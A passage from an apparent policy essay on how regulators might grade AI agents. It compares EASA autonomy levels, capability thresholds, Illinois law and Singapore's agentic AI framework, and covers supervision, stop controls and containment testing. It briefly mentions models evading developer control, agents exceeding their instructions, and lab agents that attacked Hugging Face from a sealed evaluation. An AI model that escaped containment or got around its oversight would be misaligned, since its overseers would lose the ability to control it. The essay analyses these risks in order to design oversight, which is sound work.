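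These thresholds track risk better than compute does, because they describe the harm itself. They can also apply before release. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical model needed safeguards during development as well as at release. But the thresholds are hard to test against, because finding out whether a model helps somebody build a weapon takes experts and months of work.

Capability thresholds are also easier to game than a count of operations, since the developer writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. Illinois law reduces this problem a little. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly move a threshold. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the company must check each year whether it has complied with the law, but the law doesn't tell the auditor to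 judge whether the thresholds are set at the right level.

OpenAI's Critical level already contains a point about autonomy, in the words "without human intervention". The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk contains one too. To qualify, a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the model must have contributed in one of three ways:

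- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime in a human, "with no meaningful human oversight";
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A rule based on AI levels would apply most directly to what a model does without supervision. It would not address the risk of a model assisting with weapons, where a human stays in charge throughout. A capability threshold, on the other hand, applies equally to Astra in a sealed container and Astra with a company's passwords.

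### Frameworks that grade the agent

The Singapore government's guide to agentic AI is a closer comparison for EASA's levels than any rule about models, because it is written for organisations that deploy agents. Singapore's digital minister launched it in Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version is *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

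IMDA separates an agent's *action-space*, what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its *autonomy*, the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. It then sorts sources of risk by whether they make a mistake more likely or more damaging. It lists autonomy only among the factors that make a mistake more likely, along with task complexity and exposure to outside systems. The damage depends on factors such as the field of use, access to sensitive data and whether anyone can undo the action.

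IMDA presents a case study of Dayos, an automation firm that let an agent handle its internal IT requests. Beforehand, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Role of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status inquiries | Resolves them with the person asking; no engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
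| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Finds the cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new releases of live software | None |

Dayos grants the most autonomy where it expects the least harm, so autonomy is the outcome of its risk assessment. A regulator who set assurance requirements by the level of autonomy alone would reverse this logic and put the greatest effort into password resets. That would have some justification, because an impostor who obtains a new password can read a colleague's mail, which can't be undone. But the justification would be the potential harm, which the level doesn't measure.

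Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose four scales instead of one. *Autonomy* runs from A.0 to A.5. *Efficacy*, from E.0 to E.5, combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with whether those surroundings are simulated, physical or reachable only through people. *Goal complexity* (GC) grows as a goal breaks down into more subgoals that the agent must balance and put in order, and *generality* (G) is the range of work it can do. They profile four systems:

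| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| A Waymo driverless car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo can only move stones on a simulated board and the Claude agent can operate a computer, but they have the same autonomy score. A rule based on autonomy alone would require the same evidence for both. The profiles also depend on how the system is deployed, as EASA's levels do.

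The profile has its own drawbacks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their efficacy scores as heuristics, and they give no formula for turning the profile's four scores into a single assurance requirement. The scores can also be misleading. On their matrix, an agent with a few limited actions in the physical world gets E.3, while ChatGPT-3.5 gets E.2 because it acts only through the people who read its answers. A warehouse robot that moves one kind of box could therefore score higher on efficacy than a chat assistant that a malicious user could use to do far more harm.

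For a regulator, the most useful feature of the scales for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity is that each points to a different kind of control. More autonomy calls for closer monitoring, more efficacy for stronger safety measures, and more complex goals for better ways to check whether the agent is pursuing what its user wanted. EASA's grid is similar, since a higher AI level mainly adds human factors work. Both suggest that AI levels are more useful for deciding which evidence to ask for than how much to ask for in total.

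### Three ways to use EASA's levels

The simplest design gives each model the highest level it can reach. As the discussion of the "highest capability" rule showed, this puts nearly every model at 3B, so it can't help a regulator decide which models need more assurance.

Another design classifies each deployment. The shop's programmer, or her employer, would look up the level of the agent as she has set it up and collect the evidence for that level. This reflects the human role well, but the agent can't be classified until somebody has set it up. It also leaves assessment to thousands of small deployers who can't inspect the model.

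A third design divides the job. The AI company answers for the highest level its product permits, and the deployer answers for the level it uses:

1. The AI company lists every mode that customers can reach and declares a ceiling, say 3A.
2. It produces evidence for that ceiling, including how often the agent exceeds its instructions in several settings and whether its alerts and stop controls work.
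3. The deployer declares the level it will use, at or below the ceiling, and shows that its own staff can do what the level assumes.
4. If the deployer breaks a lock to go above the ceiling, it answers for the difference, unless the AI company made the lock easy to break.

Aviation already splits responsibility similarly for landings in fog. A manufacturer certifies that an airliner can land automatically in very poor visibility, but an airline still needs its own approval to do this, which depends on its crews and procedures. An airline without that approval may fly the same aircraft but has to divert when the fog is too thick.

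The division also fits Singapore's guidance. IMDA holds the deploying organisation accountable for what its agents do, even when a vendor supplies them. It advises organisations to get disclosures about the agent's capabilities, and to choose another vendor or narrow the agent's use if the vendor lacks the necessary security features.

| Use of the levels | Follows risk | Measurable | Hard to game | Early enough |
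|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level the model can reach | No, since nearly all models get 3B | Yes | Yes, since nobody can lower the result | Yes |
| Level of each deployment | Partly | Yes, from its settings and access | No, since naming a supervisor may lower it | Before that use, but after release |
| Ceiling for the AI company, actual level for the deployer | Partly | Yes, if the company controls access | Better, since an auditor can try to break the locks | Yes, for the ceiling |

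The split doesn't work for open-weight models, because their developers can't enforce a ceiling and an honest declaration would always be 3B. A small, weak model with public weights would then need as much assurance as the strongest one. A regulator could avoid that by applying the levels only to models above a capability threshold.

### A lower level with a hundred times the harm

The levels get only "partly" for "Follows risk" in the table because they leave out how often a system acts. For example, suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful in each of two systems. One is at Level 2A, and its users catch 90% of the harmful actions. The other is at Level 3B, and nobody is watching it.

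| | Level 2A system | Level 3B system |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful actions a day | 100 | 0.1 |
| Share that users catch | 90% | None |
| Harmful actions a day that get through | 10 | 0.1 |

The system at the lower level takes ten harmful actions a day, and the unsupervised one takes one every ten days. If each action does the same damage, the lower-level system causes a hundred times as much expected harm.

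More generally, the expected harm per day is *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × *s*, where *N* is the number of actions, *p* the chance that an action is harmful, *c* the share of harmful actions that people catch, and *s* the average damage. The AI level mostly affects *c*. In this example, supervision divides the 2A system's expected harm by ten, but its greater number of actions multiplies it by a thousand. Its users would have to catch 99.9% of harmful actions to match the other system. If they caught only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, about 86 harmful actions a day would get through.

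A defender of the levels can reply that the 3B system is still ten times as dangerous per action. Similarly, CS-25 states its tolerated failure rates per flight hour, so an aircraft type with thousands in service must meet the same figure as a type with twenty. A rate per action or flight hour is the right measure for a passenger deciding whether to board, or for a shop deciding whether to trust an agent with one refund, but not for a regulator with a few dozen assessors who wants to know where their work would prevent the most harm.

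Severity can reverse the order again. Suppose each harmful action at Level 2A is a mistaken €20 refund, for a total of €200 a day, while the 3B system controls pumps at a waterworks and each harmful action costs €100,000. The 3B system's expected harm is then €10,000 a day. EASA's criticality would account for this difference. But when severity is equal, as in the original example, neither of EASA's measures would account for the difference in expected harm, because the grid doesn't include volume.

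The figures understate the risk at the lower level in one respect. With a million actions a day, one faulty update could raise the rate of harmful actions everywhere at once, and users who normally catch 90% of them would have far more to catch.

Volume is at least easy to measure, because an AI company that runs the model on its own servers can count the commands its agents issue. European law offers a precedent. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page lists the number of business and end users among the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, alongside autonomy and access to tools, which the Commission says can be decisive. A regulator could group volume into broad bands and add up related companies' figures, as Illinois does with affiliates' revenue, so that a firm couldn't lower its count by spreading its agents across subsidiaries.

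### Supervision that exists only on paper

The example assumed that users catch 90% of harmful actions, but a rule that set lighter duties for lower AI levels would also reward companies for naming supervisors who catch none.

IMDA suggests that organisations can detect careless review by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond, and by looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. A very short response time is strong evidence of carelessness, because nobody can assess a 200-line script in two seconds. A low rejection rate is more ambiguous, since it could mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent rarely makes mistakes.

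The trials with planted faults already suggested for Level 2 would settle which it is. They take more work than reading a settings page, so the levels become somewhat harder to apply once a regulator takes human authority seriously. Illinois courts and officials may face a similar question, because the state's definition of catastrophic risk depends on "meaningful" oversight and the law's list of definitions doesn't include the word.

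IMDA also recommends that systems refuse an action by default when the approval process fails, for example because the supervisor can't be reached. A regulator could make this a condition of any level below 3A. If nobody was actually doing the supervisor's job, the agent would then stop, and the company would notice quickly.

### Use inside a laboratory before release

A rule that applies only from release would miss the agents an AI company runs for its own purposes, including those that attacked Hugging Face. Classifying deployments would in principle cover them, because a company that runs agents on its own cluster is a deployer. But the AI company and the deployer are then the same organisation, which sets the ceiling, uses the model and keeps the records.

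An outside check can replace the missing second party. The Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The developer must send the state a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. The EU's rules for general-purpose models appear to require less for a research model nobody plans to release. The Illinois reporting is still slow, because a laboratory can start and finish thousands of agent runs between two summaries.

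Levels could make the internal rules quicker to apply. A laboratory might require a named engineer with a working stop control before any run at 3A, and a containment test by people outside the project before any run at 3B. Evaluations in sealed environments are harder to classify, as the Hugging Face attack showed. For a model above a capability threshold, EASA's instruction to assume the higher level in case of doubt would put these evaluations at 3B until someone independent had tested the containment. This would inconvenience researchers, who run sealed evaluations often, so a laboratory would probably build one well-tested environment and reuse it.

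### Permissions that change from day to day

Because an agent's permissions can change several times a day, a recorded level could be wrong within hours. Some of these changes happen without anyone deciding to raise the agent's autonomy. According to IMDA, when a user of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, approves file edits, the approval lasts for one session, but approval to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. A programmer who approves two or three commands a week will have a hundred or more standing permissions by the end of the year. The agent will then do most of its work without asking, even though she never switched it to a more autonomous mode.

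Under EASA's "highest capability" rule, the deployer would classify the widest set of permissions it allows and reclassify only when that limit changed. The deployer could list the events that would change the limit, such as a new password, a connection to an outside system or the first tool whose effects nobody can undo. IMDA similarly recommends that organisations define triggers for reviewing a change, because a small change to one agent can spread to others that depend on it.

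The drawback is that a company that lets its staff choose any mode will always be at level 3B. It can get a lower level by restricting the modes staff can choose, which the rule should encourage, but it may decide that the flexibility is worth producing the extra evidence.

### Severe misuse at low levels

No adjustment to the levels addresses the risk of a Level 1B chat assistant helping someone make a weapon, since better supervision by that person would make things worse. Volume bands don't help either, because one conversation may be enough to give that help.

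A regulator would have to handle this case with a separate threshold that applies regardless of AI level. CB-1 and CB-2 are thresholds of this kind. EASA has set a precedent by using a separate scale for its information security objectives. The Illinois definition sensibly excludes information that the public can already find in much the same form.

A regulator needs a capability threshold, but the threshold alone is not enough to decide how much assurance a model needs. It measures what the model could help people do, and does not determine who should supervise the model when it acts on its own. A company could meet every demand by filtering dangerous questions and locking its server room, and still let the same model run unsupervised in a hospital's records system.

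### The case for using the levels

Classifying a deployment by AI level takes little effort. An assessor needs a description of the work, the list of modes and what the agent can access, whereas a capability evaluation needs specialist testers and many runs of the model. A hospital or a small shop could do this basic classification itself. Checking whether its reviewers catch faults would take more effort, but a regulator could reserve that check for high-volume or high-severity uses.

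To assign an EASA AI level, a deployer must also identify the end user and say what she can stop. A laboratory that tries to classify its group of agents may find that nobody is responsible for watching them, which it would not learn from counting training operations.

The strongest argument for using AI levels is that they give developers a reason to restrict a model after training. A compute rule doesn't, because the compute figure can't be reduced once the model is trained. A company can lower its system's level by removing a mode, withdrawing a password or requiring a person to release each change. If the evidence for Level 3B is expensive, some customers will accept an agent that stops at 2B. The incentive works only if the lower level depends on the errors users actually catch.

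Used this way, an AI level would determine what kind of evidence a regulator required, while capability, severity and volume would determine how much. The entries below extend EASA's definitions to general-purpose agents, and EASA has not proposed any of them.

| Level the product permits | Evidence that the level would add |
|---|---|
| 1B | Trials of whether users reject bad advice |
| 2A and 2B | Trials of how many planted faults users catch and whether they can undo them in time |
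| 3A | Tests that alerts reach a person who can act on them, and that stopping leaves things safe |
| 3B | Tests that the agent can't exceed its limits, and a cap on the damage it could do alone |

The rows for Level 2 are the best supported, because EASA already has detailed objectives for teamwork between people and systems in Issue 02. Most long-running agents would fall under Level 3, for which EASA has only draft objectives, so a regulator of frontier models would have to write much of the evidence standard for that level itself.
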